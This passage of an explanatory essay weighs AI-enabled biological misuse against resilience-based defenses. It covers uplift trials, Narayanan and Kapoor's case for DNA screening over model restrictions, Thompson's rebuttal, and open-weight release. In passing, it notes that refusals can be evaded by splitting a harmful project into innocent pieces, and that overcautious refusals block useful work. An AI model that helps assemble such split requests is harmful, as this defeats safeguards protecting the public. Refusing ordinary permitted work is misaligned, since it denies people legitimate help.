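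Opinions differ on how much the need for hands-on skill still protects the public. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience to stop them. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* in September that chatbots like Claude had so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk, but he expected that models trained directly on genetic data could change this (Enikos, 2026).

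*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests that novices may have been the wrong people to study in the trial. Trained biologists are closer to being able to make a weapon and can recognize a model's mistakes, so AI may make some of them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. The people whose biology accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 were scientists.

Forecasters still give the remaining barriers substantial weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

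### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email can be marketing or part of a fraud, and only the sender knows which. Refusals therefore either block useful work or fail against people who split a harmful project into innocent pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen email filters and secure browsers, which stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

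*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses the history of computer security to support its argument. It says that governments didn't respond to worms by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies improved their operating systems, tested and patched their software and paid people to report flaws. Everyone had free access to automatic tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. The paper concedes that the transition was painful and that for a while teenagers could take down major websites. It also predicts that AI-assisted attacks will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

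For biology, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and have trusted experts look for gaps. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, and these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. They think restricting access to capable models is brittle, because it relies on one barrier that a leaked model or a cheaper training method could break. Nuclear controls rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, and AI has no equivalent.

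The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, accepts much of their account of AI's economic effects but not this part. He argues that AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from releasing some products. Bostrom's argument supports such measures for any technology that would let small groups kill on a mass scale. People who think this way accept that society learned to live with computer worms, but object that it learned by suffering them first, and that a biological equivalent could kill millions before anyone could adapt.

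The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Neither expects a model's safeguards to hold against everyone, and both see value in DNA screening. In November 2026 the American government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Britain is setting up an AI biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

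The two sides disagree about how to act when nobody knows the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation with 200 groups because there is no record of similar events, and no precise model, from which to estimate the numbers. They prefer policies that help whatever the true risk is, and they think a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people who have done no harm. Thompson's side would answer that waiting for evidence is also a gamble, and a bad one if the evidence would be an outbreak. Even if nobody can estimate the number of capable groups, the tolerable failure rate still shrinks as that number grows.

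The history of computer security can't settle this, because the systems involved could be repaired after they failed. On biology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that the need for materials, equipment and skill will stop most people who get help from a model. In the calculation, they are betting that *s* is small and that governments can keep it small. The trial gives them some support, and the 2026 studies give them less. They also doubt that the American government can keep *s* small, calling its record on resilience underwhelming. That is a reason to want some restrictions in the meantime, and they accept that limits on access might help in the short run.

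The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor tentatively favor open releases because they spread defensive tools and keep a few companies from controlling the technology, though they concede that openness could make a future superintelligent AI harder to control. The METR post proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with developers tightening their safeguards if one finds a larger effect. It adds that this works only if the danger between trials is tolerable and the release is somewhat reversible, which releasing a model's weights is not.
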